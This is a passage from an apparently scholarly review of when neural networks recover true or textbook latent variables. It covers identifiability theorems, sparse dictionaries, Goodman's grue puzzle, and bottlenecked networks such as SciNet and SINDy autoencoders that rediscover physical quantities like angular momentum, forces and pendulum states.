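The camera turns states into pixels the same way in both batches, so its effect cancels out when they are compared. The comparison gives the size of the angle whatever variables a network uses, and comparing the third batch with the first gives the size of the velocity. The twisted variables are not independent in the second and third batches, so a model whose variables must be independent in every batch cannot use them.

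In general, the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues requires nm + 1 sufficiently different labels for n latent variables with m changing parameters each, or three for the pendulum. The variables can then usually be recovered up to their order and a rescaling of each, though in the simplest models only their squares can be. If the variables are Gaussian and their means change while their variances stay fixed, a rotation can still go undetected. On artificial data with five sources and 40 labelled segments, the latent variables learned by their method had an average correlation above 95% with the true sources. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two versions designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources.

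These data met the assumptions by design. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that changing variances are prominent in brain recordings and natural video, and compare them to changes in the volatility of financial prices, so this assumption probably holds for much real data. Independence given the label is much harder to check, because nobody observes the sources. The guarantee also assumes, as *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out, infinite data and training that finds the best possible solution. It covers only continuous observations, which excludes text. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim about discrete observations after finding an error in the proof.

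Time can provide constraints even without labels. If two voices are independent, each is also independent of the other's past, so every delay adds a condition that the recovered signals must meet. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 that these conditions are enough to recover the signals when each one depends sufficiently on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian. The pendulum in the example is Gaussian, and its two variables are independent only when compared at the same moment, because the velocity now equals the angle a quarter of a cycle later. State variables in physics usually influence one another like this, so a theory that assumes independent signals fits them poorly.

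### Limits on the decoder and on prediction errors

Another approach restricts the mapping from latent variables to data. Buchholz and colleagues prove that independent sources are recoverable if this mapping preserves angles, apart from the usual exception for Gaussians. They also prove that preserving volume is not enough. The pendulum's twist, for example, preserves area exactly but not angles, because it shears small squares into slanted shapes.

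There is little reason to think cameras preserve angles in this sense. A looser condition requires only that changes in different latent variables move the output in perpendicular directions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) shows that such a condition excludes many false solutions, including Darmois's. Buchholz and colleagues cite evidence that training a variational autoencoder promotes this condition, which may be why these networks often find meaningful variables even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

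Recent work also uses a model's prediction errors to identify variables. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that a model whose errors in predicting the next latent state are Gaussian recovers the true variables up to an affine map, which is a linear mixture plus a constant shift. This would be relevant to the pendulum if random air currents scattered its state in a small round cloud around the expected position. The twist would stretch the cloud, more so for larger swings, so the errors in u and v would no longer have the assumed form. A perfectly predictable pendulum provides no such errors to learn from. Even with them, a model could still learn the sum and difference of angle and velocity instead of the two variables themselves, because an affine map relates the two pairs. *DSReg* (2026) describes a similar limit for networks trained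 to give related inputs matching representations. This training alone identifies the variables only up to a linear mixture.

Researchers may not need exact uniqueness. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, prove that uniqueness fails almost everywhere in the models they study, but that the set of parameters giving the same data shrinks extremely fast as the number of observed variables p grows, at a rate of exp(−c(log p)²). With many measurements, the remaining ambiguity hardly affects the estimates. This can't be true of arbitrary decoders. Adding pixels to the pendulum video doesn't exclude the twist, because a decoder can undo the twist before drawing any pixels.

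### When sparse codes are unique

When a model recovers latent variables only up to a linear map, sparsity can remove the remaining mixture. Suppose only one of two features is active at a time, so that every data point lies on one of two axes. After a 45-degree rotation, describing a point takes two numbers instead of one, so a learner penalized for active features will rotate back. Klindt and colleagues combine this idea with a theorem that certain classifiers recover latent variables up to a linear map. If at most K of N features are active at once, a layer of M units generally holds enough information to recover them when M is larger than about K ln(N/K). For a million features with 50 active, that is roughly 500 units, ignoring a constant factor. However, the classifier theorem requires as many units as latent variables, so it does not directly cover a layer with fewer. Klindt and colleagues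 also note that the encoder in a standard sparse autoencoder is too simple to achieve the best possible recovery.

That calculation assumes the true directions are known, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which only one dictionary fits. They assume that a model's activations are exact sums of at most K features from a fixed dictionary, and that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that describes all the activations exactly needs at least K active features for some inputs, and a dictionary smaller than the original needs at least 2K for some inputs.

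In one illustration, a person sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which would take both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". If trees and sidewalks never appeared apart, no amount of data could separate them.

Real text surely does not contain every combination of features, so the strict condition fails. Peng and colleagues therefore also prove an approximate version for dictionaries that are too small, and test it on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in all the larger ones, up to 131,072 entries. However, sparse autoencoders also learn different features when only the random seed changes. For the pendulum, sparsity does not help, because angle and velocity are both nonzero at almost every moment.

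It is also hard to check whether a trained network has found the true variables. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) separates agreement between training runs from agreement with the truth. A hundred runs could agree on u and v even if those are not the true variables. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that even when the true variables are known, every common measure fails in at least one ordinary setting. For instance, the correlation score that Khemakhem and colleagues used can wrongly reach 0.97 when the true variables are correlated with one another.

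### Grue and natural properties

The scrambled pendulum resembles a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

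Goodman argued that whether a property's definition mentions a date depends on the starting vocabulary, so the date in grue's definition does not show that grue is artificial. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would find green odd, because they would have to define it as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Likewise, someone who started with u and v for the pendulum would calculate the angle as u cos(kr²) + v sin(kr²), and would think of the angle as the twisted variable.

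W. V. O. Quine discussed a closer parallel in "On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World" (1975). Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics produces a theory that contradicts the usual one but implies exactly the same observations. Quine counted the two versions as one theory in different words, because reinterpreting the terms turns one into the other. He was more troubled by rival theories that no such translation could reconcile. By his standard, a network that uses u and v has the ordinary theory of the pendulum in an unfamiliar vocabulary.

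Vocabulary still affects how a learner generalizes. Suppose a network that uses u and v has to learn from examples whether the arm is to the right of centre, and all the examples come from swings of size 2. On those swings u equals θ, so the rule "u is positive" is always correct. On swings of size √2, u equals −θ, so the same rule is wrong whenever the arm is off centre. This is Goodman's problem with the size of the swing in place of the date.

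Goodman's own solution was to project the predicates with a better record of use in past predictions, which favours "green". David Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that things which share them really resemble each other, and that a theory's simplicity should be measured in terms of those properties. This breaks the symmetry by appealing to the world instead of to anyone's language. Natural latents are a recent attempt to define similarly privileged variables statistically. They are variables that make parts of the world independent of each other once they are known, and that can be worked out from each part alone.

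The pendulum example gives Lewis's answer some support. The law of free swinging is equally short in both vocabularies, but the law for pushes is short only in terms of angle and velocity. Choosing the simplest laws is more likely to pick out the textbook variables when one vocabulary has to cover many kinds of event.

Even if some properties are natural, a learner need not favour them. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine suggested that evolution explains why human judgements of similarity suit the world, since creatures that generalised badly tended to die before reproducing. Which properties a network favours depends on its architecture, training objective and data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning the true factors requires suitable biases in the model and matching structure in the data. If a network is trained only on free swings, its data contain no pushes that would favour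 keeping velocity separate from angle.

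## Bottlenecked networks that recovered textbook variables

Several networks have learned variables that physics textbooks use. Requiring a network to predict accurately with few units is not enough to single out those variables, so something else in each experiment must have favoured them. Usually it was an assumption the researchers added, such as that the causes vary independently or that the law of motion has few terms.

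### Questions and independent causes

SciNet, which Iten and colleagues described in a 2018 preprint and published in 2020, resembles an autoencoder. But its decoder receives both the latent numbers and a question, such as "where will the particle be at time t?", and outputs an answer instead of a copy of the observation.

In most of the experiments, the training score also included the variational autoencoder's penalty on information. Iten and colleagues use it for a second purpose, which is to make the latent units independent of each other. The justification is an inequality:

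D_KL[ p(z) ‖ p(z₁)p(z₂)… ] ≤ average over x of D_KL[ p(z|x) ‖ h(z) ]

The left side measures how far the units are from being independent across the data set. The right side is the penalty, where x is an observation and h(z) is a standard bell curve for each unit. Reducing the penalty therefore limits how strongly the units can depend on each other. The penalty is used because an experimenter can usually vary physically meaningful parameters separately, so those parameters should be uncorrelated in the data.

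In the first experiment, SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum over five seconds and predicted its position at a given time up to ten seconds after the start. The simulation treated the pendulum as a weight on a spring. Every swing began with the same amplitude and phase, so the motion depended only on the spring constant κ (5 to 10) and the damping factor b (0.5 to 1). SciNet had three latent units. After training, its typical error was below 2% of the starting amplitude. One unit varied almost linearly with b and hardly changed with κ, a second varied almost linearly with κ and hardly changed with b, and the third stayed nearly constant.

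The independence penalty cannot fully explain this clean separation. Locatello and colleagues proved that if κ and b are independent, so are infinitely many pairs that mix them. The network must have had some further bias towards the unmixed pair, perhaps the tendency of variational autoencoders to make different units move the output in perpendicular directions. It is also unclear whether the second unit represents κ or the frequency of the swing. With a mass of 1, the frequency is √(κ − b²/4), which is close to √κ over these ranges. As κ goes from 5 to 10, √κ departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its range. A unit that tracks κ "almost linearly" could therefore be tracking the frequency, and Iten and colleagues describe it as both.

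In the second experiment a free particle hits another particle that is rotating on the end of a rod. The network saw five noisy, timed positions of each particle before the collision. The question gave the free particle's path afterwards and a time, and the network had to say where the rotating particle would be. A physicist would use the total angular momentum, which the collision does not change. With masses and rod length equal to 1, it is

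J = ω − v

where ω is the rod's angular velocity and v is the free particle's sideways velocity. If ω is 2 and v is −1 before the collision, J is 3. If the free particle leaves with v = 0.5, the rod must then be turning at 3.5. SciNet predicted the position to within 4% of the rod's length, and its latent unit tracked J.

This network had only one latent unit, so latent variables could not mix, and Iten and colleagues set the independence penalty to zero. The question determined what the unit had to encode. Once the free particle's later path is known, the answer depends on the earlier motion only through J, so any single smooth number that supports correct answers must be J or a recoding of it. The experiment shows that a conserved quantity can emerge from a suitable question, but the researchers had to choose that question and the number of latent units.

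The third experiment used qubits, the simplest quantum systems. A complete description of n qubits in a pure state takes 2 × 2ⁿ − 2 real numbers. SciNet received the outcome probabilities of a fixed set of measurements and had to predict the probability for another. Iten and colleagues trained networks of different widths, three times each, and kept the best run. The error fell until the width matched the formula, at two for one qubit and six for two. When the initial measurements were not enough to determine the state, the error stayed high at every width, so the method can also reveal that an experiment is missing information.

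Iten and colleagues also prove that a network with a smooth decoder needs at least as many latent units as there are degrees of freedom relevant to the questions. The number of units therefore has a clear meaning, but the qubit experiment tests only that number. The states of one qubit form a sphere, which no continuous pair of coordinates can cover, so adding a third unit reduced the error slightly. They say the same problem makes the individual units hard to interpret.

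### Mars and the Sun

The best-known SciNet result concerns the solar system. Earth and Mars circle a simulated Sun at constant speeds. The encoder receives two angles, the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and turns them into two latent numbers. To move forward a week, the network may only add a constant to each:

r(t + 1 week) = r(t) + c

The network learns the constants along with its weights during training, and a decoder converts each r back into angles seen from Earth. Iten and colleagues drew their training sequences from 3,665 weekly positions spanning Copernicus's lifetime. The trained network predicted both angles with a typical error below 0.4% of a full circle (about 1.4 degrees).

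Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts one way against the stars but sometimes reverses for several weeks, so its position doesn't change by a constant step. Seen from the Sun, Earth advances about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7. These heliocentric angles fit the constant-step rule, but so does any weighted sum of them, such as their simple sum, which advances about 10.6 degrees a week. The two latent numbers were weighted sums of this kind. A linear probe could recover each planet's angle from them, so each angle corresponded to a direction in the representation rather than to a single unit.

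Variables other than weighted sums also fit. The difference between 3.7 times Earth's angle and 6.9 times Mars's angle stays constant as the planets move, so a network could add any function of that difference to either latent number and still obey the rule. The same freedom allowed the scrambled pendulum variables, where the shift in phase depended on the energy. The network probably avoided these more complicated variables because training tends to favour smooth, simple functions.

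The result also depends on the orbits being circular. Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, and its angle as seen from the Sun runs up to about 11 degrees ahead of or behind steady motion. On real observations, the constant step would favour the mean anomaly, which is also a textbook quantity but is not the direction of Mars from the Sun.

### From a constant step to a second-order law

Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, replaced the constant step with a much looser assumption, that the latent variables h follow some differential equation:

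dh/dt = f(h, V)

Here f is another neural network, and V is any outside condition the experimenter controls. They trained models of several widths and chose the narrowest one that did not clearly increase the error. On the same planetary problem, they again found two variables that were weighted sums of the heliocentric angles. The learned f was roughly constant, so they did not have to assume steady motion in advance.

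Their other simulations also gave mixtures. For a body moving under gravity, the two latent variables were weighted sums of the body's distance r from the central mass and the rate of change of r. A third network learned from the probability density of a quantum particle, which describes where the particle is likely to be found, under 2,000 random potentials V. Its latent variables were weighted sums of the wave function ψ and its slope, although the data contained only the density ρ = ψ².

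A comparison of the two possible laws suggests why the wave function emerged. In the units used, with primes for rates of change along the particle's path,

ψ″ = Vψ

ρ″ = (ρ′)²/(2ρ) + 2Vρ

The second law follows from the first, but it requires dividing by the density, which causes problems wherever the density is zero. A network that stored the density and its slope would have to learn this more awkward law.

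To separate the mixtures, Li and colleagues then imposed a second-order law, which is the usual kind in physics. One latent variable had to be the rate of change of the other:

h₁′ = h₂, h₂′ = f(h₁, h₂, V)

With this constraint, one unit tracked distance and the other tracked its rate of change, and in the quantum case one tracked ψ and the other its slope. The quantum case shows how the constraint works. Suppose the first unit still held a mixture, h₁ = ψ + aψ′. The second would then have to be h₂ = ψ′ + aVψ, and

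h₁ − a·h₂ = (1 − a²V)ψ

The decoder would need to know V to recover ψ from the two units, but it does not receive V, so the mixture fails unless a is zero. Like the pushes on the pendulum, the varying potential reveals a difference between variables that a fixed environment would hide. A second-order law without such variation would not be enough, since the scrambled pendulum variables also obey one.

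The constraint did not separate the variables in the fourth simulation, a silver atom in a uniform magnetic field B. Its wave function has two components, for the two directions of the atom's spin, and the network saw only the total density ψ₁² + ψ₂². The components obey

ψ₁″ = (V + B)ψ₁, ψ₂″ = (V − B)ψ₂

The network needed four latent variables, which is the correct number, but they remained mixtures of the two components and their slopes. At least some of this mixing was unavoidable, because rotating the pair (ψ₁, ψ₂) leaves the sum of squares unchanged. The rotated components also still obey second-order laws, although each law now involves both components. Neither the data nor the constraint therefore favored the textbook pair.

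### Laws with few terms

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, applied a sparsity constraint to the law of motion instead of the latent units. An autoencoder compresses the data to a few variables z, whose rates of change must follow

ż = Θ(z)Ξ

Θ(z) is a library of candidate terms that the researchers choose in advance, such as z₁, z₁² and z₁z₂, and Ξ holds the coefficient of each term. The training loss combines the reconstruction error, the errors in predicted rates of change, and a penalty on the size of the coefficients. At regular intervals during training, the method deletes every term whose coefficient is below 0.1. The encoder therefore has to find variables in which the law has few terms.

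Their main test was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables and seven terms:

ż₁ = 10z₂ − 10z₁

ż₂ = 28z₁ − z₁z₃ − z₂

ż₃ = z₁z₂ − 2.67z₃

They hid the three variables in 128 measurements, each a fixed combination of the variables and their cubes. The library contained every product of up to three variables, which gives 20 candidates for each equation. The best short model was

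ż₁ = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂

ż₂ = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃

ż₃ = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂

Like the original equations, the learned equations have seven terms, but the terms are arranged differently, mostly because z₃ is measured from a different starting point. Measuring the original z₃ from 28 instead of zero removes a term from the second equation and adds a constant to the third, so the total stays at seven. After Champion and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned variables, the equations had the original form, with 27.7 in place of 28 and 2.7 in place of 2.67. The researchers could not have chosen between the two versions by counting terms, and they needed to know the original equations to find the right shift.

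Sparsity was also less reliable than this example suggests. Of ten training runs that differed only in their starting weights, two produced a seven-term law, two produced ten terms, one produced eleven, and five produced fifteen or more. All ten left less than 1% of the variance unexplained. Champion and colleagues highlighted a seven-term model because it was the shortest, but the ten-term models were the most accurate. The ten-term model they describe in detail had less than a third of the seven-term model's error in predicting how the measurements change, so someone who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong equations.

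On simulated video of a pendulum, five of ten runs with one latent unit and a second-order law found the correct equation, z̈ = −sin z. The library again helped determine the variable, because including sin z favours the angle in radians over other multiples of it. If z were twice the angle, for example, the law would be z̈ = −2 sin(z/2), which is not a multiple of sin z.

The method needs almost noise-free data because it relies on estimated rates of change. Later versions address this weakness. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) combines the autoencoder with Bayesian sparse regression, which had already made the search for equations more robust to noisy or scarce data. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) removes noise as part of the same training process.

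### Messages that add up to forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used both sparsity and addition in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. Their graph network treats each particle as a node and each pair of particles as a link. For each link, one small network calculates a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at a particle, and a second small network uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. In Newton's mechanics, the forces on a body also add up and determine its acceleration.

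This similarity does not by itself make the messages forces, because the message network can output anything. Cranmer and colleagues give a short argument for why they should be related. Let φ be the function that turns a total message into a net force, ignoring mass. If the predictions are perfect for any number of neighbours, φ must give the right force for each neighbour alone and for all of them together:

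φ(e₁ + e₂ + …) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂) + …

A smooth function with this property is linear. If a message also has as many components as a force, φ can be inverted, and each message must be a linear transformation of the true force. If messages were instead the cubes of forces, two neighbours pulling with forces of 3 and 4 would send 27 and 64. The cube root of their sum is about 4.5, but the net force is 7. Summing the messages therefore rules out most of the recodings that an ordinary bottleneck allows.

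They compared networks with 100 message components and no constraint, networks with as many components as the space has dimensions, and networks with 100 components and a penalty on message size. The table gives results for three forces in three dimensions. The fit is the share of variance in the most active message components explained by a weighted sum of the true force components. Errors are comparable only within a row.

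| Force | Fit, no constraint | Fit, 3 components | Fit, sparsity penalty | Error, no constraint | Error, 3 components | Error, sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.090 |
| Gravity (1/r²) | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Electric charges | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For springs and gravity, the constraints changed the prediction error only modestly but changed the messages greatly. The unconstrained networks predicted the accelerations nearly as well, so they must have carried information about the forces somewhere, but their most active components were almost unrelated to the forces. For charges, however, the sparse network had the lowest error of the three, yet its main components were still unrelated to the force. Cranmer and colleagues overstate the result when they say that all the constrained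 networks learned messages highly correlated with the forces. A fourth version, with the variational autoencoder's penalty, predicted much worse and gave fits between 0.2 and 0.9.

They then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the strongest message component. Breaking the network into parts makes this search much easier. If two unknown functions each require a search through a billion formulas, searching for both together means a billion billion combinations, but searching for them separately means only two billion formulas. For springs in two dimensions, the result simplifies to about

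(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy give the neighbour's relative position and r is its distance. This is the force of a spring with a natural length of 1, measured along a slanted axis. As the argument predicts, the network had no reason to use the x and y axes of the textbook.

Cranmer and colleagues also built a version in which the network added up energies, and they used the standard equations of mechanics to calculate the motion from the total. Trained on the same simulations, this version gave formulas for potential energy instead of force, such as one proportional to q₁q₂/r for two charges. Force and energy both describe these systems correctly, so the researchers' choice of architecture determined which one the network learned.

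Their last case had no known answer. In a simulation of the universe's dark matter, they predicted how much denser than average the matter is around each of 215,854 clumps, called halos, from the properties of nearby halos. The sparse network used just one message component, and symbolic regression turned it into a new formula:

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇)

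Here δᵢ is the excess density, M is a halo's mass, the sum covers the neighbours, and the Cs are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one the researchers designed by hand, though theirs had only three constants to adjust instead of seven. When they repeated the process without the densest 20% of halos, they got a formula of the same form. Its error on the excluded halos was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network, even though the network had fitted the training data better. The formula therefore generalized beyond the training data, but without an established law nobody can say whether eᵢ is the right concept. Lemos and colleagues later applied the same general approach to the real solar system.

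### Learning from measurements

All of these networks learned from simulations, but Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues used measured data in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy (the energy needed to separate a nucleus into protons and neutrons), from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each network learned a list of numbers, or embedding, for each possible proton count and neutron count. These embeddings had many dimensions, and the researchers compressed them only after training, by projecting them onto the three directions in which they varied most.

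The neutron embeddings formed a helix ordered by neutron count. Nuclei are unusually stable at certain "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 28, 50 and 82, which physicists explain by filled shells. These numbers appeared as kinks or clusters along the helix. Nuclei with even neutron counts are more stable than those with odd counts because neutrons pair up, and this produced a regular wobble in the helix. Besides inspecting the embeddings visually, the researchers fitted a mathematical helix to them and altered its parameters to see what each one did.

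The researchers gave the network no theory of shells or pairing. This match is still looser than the others, because a kink at 50 shows that the network treats 50 as special, but not that it represents a filled shell. The researchers also fitted their helix to the part of the projection that looked most like a helix. The same helix appeared when they trained on artificial data from the liquid drop model (a standard formula for binding energy) with shell corrections, so the shape probably follows from regularities that physicists had already written down.

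The pendulum study by Martini and colleagues used real video and made two assumptions about time. The same encoder must describe earlier and later frames, and the later latent state must equal the earlier one plus a small change that a second network calculates. Training minimises

I(X; Z_X) + I(Y; Z_Y) − 100 × I(Z_X; Z_Y)

where X and Y are the earlier and later frames, Z_X and Z_Y are their latent descriptions, and I is mutual information. The first two terms penalise the information kept about each set of frames, and the third, which dominates, rewards prediction.

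The resulting ring-shaped map of angle and velocity is surprising, because any smooth recoding of the latent numbers would predict equally well. Martini and colleagues make this point and call the match with the textbook geometry unexpected. The penalty terms pull the points towards a round cloud, which helps explain why a flat ring appeared instead of a cylinder, but many scrambled versions of the ring would also satisfy the penalties. The rest of the explanation is presumably that these small networks learn simple functions.

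The result also depended on which training run they used. With two latent units, a probe on the best of ten runs recovered the angle to within 0.28 degrees, but the average error over all ten was 13.5 degrees. With eight units, the average error was 0.23 degrees. Training was therefore less reliable when the layer had the right width, as Chen and colleagues also found. Allowing spare units and measuring the intrinsic dimension afterwards was safer. Martini and colleagues chose among runs by how much predictive information the latent numbers carried in new videos. This method needs no labels, so researchers could also use it for a system whose variables they don't know.

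### Did the researchers build in the answer?

In some cases, these networks largely found what their designers had put there. SciNet's collision network had one bottleneck unit and was trained to answer a question that depended on one conserved quantity. Champion and colleagues supplied the number of latent variables and a library that contained every term of the correct law. The constant step in the planetary experiment suits circular orbits seen from the Sun but very few other motions in astronomy.

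The designers can reply that none of the constraints specifies the quantity that emerged. SciNet was given no information about the Sun's point of view. Cranmer and colleagues used the same architecture for several different forces, and the sparsity penalty meant they did not have to specify how many components a force has. Li and colleagues recovered the heliocentric angles after dropping the constant-step constraint. Iten and colleagues also note that simulated data do not restrict a network to the theory that generated them, since a different formulation with the same predictions would fit just as well.

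The reply is partly convincing, but a general constraint can still favour one description over another. Physicists learned over several centuries to look for additive influences, second-order laws and equations with few terms. Building these expectations into a network helps it find textbook variables in systems that resemble the ones physicists learned from. Even in those systems, the choice between force and energy depends heavily on such constraints. Iten and colleagues accept this in principle, since they describe a good set of parameters as something researchers choose rather than a property of the system. Nobody knows which constraint would have the same effect for a living cell or an economy.

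Researchers also recognised most of these successes by comparing the learned variables with a known answer. The table lists what each study supplied and recovered, and which of the five senses of a match it tested. Most of the tests concern the number of variables, the information they hold and whether they are separate. Whether the decoder uses the variables is less of a concern in a strict bottleneck, because it has little else to work from.

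| Study and system | Constraint supplied | What the network recovered | Sense of match tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iten and colleagues: damped pendulum | Three units, independence penalty | Spring constant (or frequency) and damping | 1 (number), 3 (own units) |
| Iten and colleagues: collision | One unit, question about the other particle | Total angular momentum | 2 (information), 3 (own unit) |
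| Iten and colleagues: one and two qubits | Independence penalty, several widths compared | Two and six variables | 1 (number) |
| Iten and colleagues: Sun and Mars | Two units, constant weekly step | Weighted sums of heliocentric angles | 3 (own directions, not own units) |
| Li and colleagues: gravity, quantum particle | Second-order law | Distance and its rate of change; wave function and its slope | 1 (number), 3 (own units) |
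| Li and colleagues: atom with spin | Second-order laws | Mixtures of four textbook variables | 1 (number), 3 (own directions, not own units) |
| Champion and colleagues: Lorenz system | Three units, few terms from a library | Lorenz equations after a shift and rescaling, in the highlighted run | 3 (own units, judged by the equations) |
| Champion and colleagues: pendulum | One unit, second-order law with few terms | Pendulum equation, in 5 of 10 runs | 3 (own unit, judged by the equation) |
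| Cranmer and colleagues: interacting particles | Added messages, few or small components | Linear transformations of most forces | 3 (own directions) |
| Cranmer and colleagues: dark matter | Added messages, sparsity penalty | New formula for excess density | None, since no established law exists |
| Kitouni and colleagues: atomic nuclei | An embedding for each count, projection afterwards | Helix with shell and pairing effects | 2 (information, by inspection), 4 (use, in part) |
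| Martini and colleagues: filmed pendulum | Shared encoder, small changes over time | Angle and angular velocity, up to a recoding | 1 (number), 2 (information) |

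## Accurate models whose variables did not match the textbook

Some networks predict well using variables that matched no textbook concept when researchers first examined them. An alien encoding is a representation that supports accurate prediction but matches no human concept anyone has found. Whether an encoding counts as alien therefore depends on how hard people have looked, and several stopped counting as alien once someone tried a different description.

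### Counting the variables of a lava lamp

In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues trained networks on videos of nine systems. Some were simulations, such as a single pendulum. Real footage showed a double pendulum (one arm hanging from the end of another), a lava lamp, a fire, and an "air dancer", the inflatable figure that flails outside car dealerships.

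Narrowing the bottleneck directly had failed, so the researchers worked in two stages. They first trained a network to predict the next frames through a wide layer and estimated how many dimensions the points in that layer occupied. They then trained a second network to compress each point into that many numbers and reconstruct the point from them. They call these numbers neural state variables.

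The estimate uses a method that Levina and Bickel published in 2004, based on how quickly a point gains neighbours as the search widens. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. If T_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

d = 1 ÷ [ average of ln(T_k / T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1 ]

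The logarithms average 1 on a line but about 0.25 in four dimensions, because most of the k neighbours there lie nearly as far away as the last one.

The method estimated that the double pendulum has 4.7 variables, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). The true number is four, because each arm has an angle and an angular velocity. Ordinary rounding would have given five, but Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number, presumably because mechanical variables come in pairs of a position and a velocity. It is not known whether rounding to an even number is also appropriate for a fire.

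*Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (Zhang and Lipson, 2024) later analysed the same nine systems with a different network and an estimator that compares both distances and angles between neighbours.

| System | True number | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and Lipson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Air dancer | Unknown | 8 | 3.6 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 | 5.0 |
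| Flames | Unknown | 24 | 8.0 |

*Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) also finds about four variables for the double pendulum, by measuring how much information earlier frames contain about later ones. For systems whose true number of variables is unknown, the count depends heavily on the method. When Zhang and Lipson applied their estimator to Chen and colleagues' network design, the lava lamp still came out at about 5, so most of the drop from 8 probably comes from the estimator. The same combination gave 4.5 for an elastic pendulum that has six variables, so it can undercount.

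### The two variables nobody could name

Two of the four double-pendulum variables loosely tracked the angles of the arms. The team tried to match the other two to angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energy, and various combinations of known quantities, but nothing fitted well. Boyuan Chen, who led the work, was confident that the set was valid because it predicted well, but told Columbia Engineering that "we don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking". Whenever the researchers restarted training, the number of variables stayed the same but the variables themselves changed, as one would expect from identifiability theory.

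Using regression, Chen and colleagues could recover the angles from the learned variables to within about 10 degrees, but the angular velocities only to within about 88 and 127 degrees per second. For comparison, an arm swinging 30 degrees to each side at the pendulum's slower natural frequency passes the bottom at about 190 degrees per second. If the four learned variables were an exact recoding of the four textbook variables, a good enough regression would recover the velocities much more accurately.

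The network may have stored velocity imprecisely partly because it was scored on the next couple of frames, where precise velocity would barely improve its predictions. The videos run at 60 frames per second, so an error of 88 degrees per second misplaces an arm by only 1.5 degrees in the next frame, and an error of 127 degrees per second misplaces it by about 2 degrees. Both are small compared with the 10-degree error in the angles. Some of what looked like an unfamiliar concept may therefore have been a familiar one stored imprecisely.

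The variables may also have been hard to interpret because they jumped. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (Huang, Cho and Chen, 2024), a follow-up from Chen's group, by then at Duke University, reports that variables trained the original way jumped even while the filmed objects moved smoothly. For the single pendulum, the largest jump from one frame to the next in a typical video was about 70% of the variables' range. The encoder had given very different codes to nearly identical states. A small regression network, which tends to learn smooth functions, would struggle to undo that.

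Huang and colleagues added two terms to the training score. One penalises long steps between neighbouring frames, and the other spreads the codes evenly over a fixed box, because otherwise the network could avoid long steps by shrinking everything to a point. The largest leap fell to about 12% of the range, with similar prediction accuracy. They then trained a further network, F, to give the rate of change of the new variables V:

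dV/dt = F(V)

With this equation they could study the pendulum without naming any of its variables. They searched for points where F is zero, meaning nothing changes, and decoded them into pictures, which showed both arms hanging straight down. How F varies near such a point also gives the frequencies of small swings. They obtained 16.1 and 6.9 radians per second for the double pendulum, where mechanics predicts 14.0 and 6.4, and 5.2 for the single pendulum, where it predicts 5.4.

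These frequencies are useful evidence because they don't depend on the choice of variables. Let J be the table of numbers that describes how the textbook variables change near the resting point. In any smooth recoding, the corresponding table is

J′ = G J G⁻¹

where G describes how the new variables respond to small changes in the old ones. J and J′ always have the same eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues determine the frequencies. Agreement therefore suggests that the learned variables are a recoding of the textbook ones, at least near rest. The evidence is rough, since the estimate of 16.1 has a standard error of 2.3 over three training runs. It also concerns the smoothed variables, not the ones from 2022, and the rotated pendulum variables would pass the same test.

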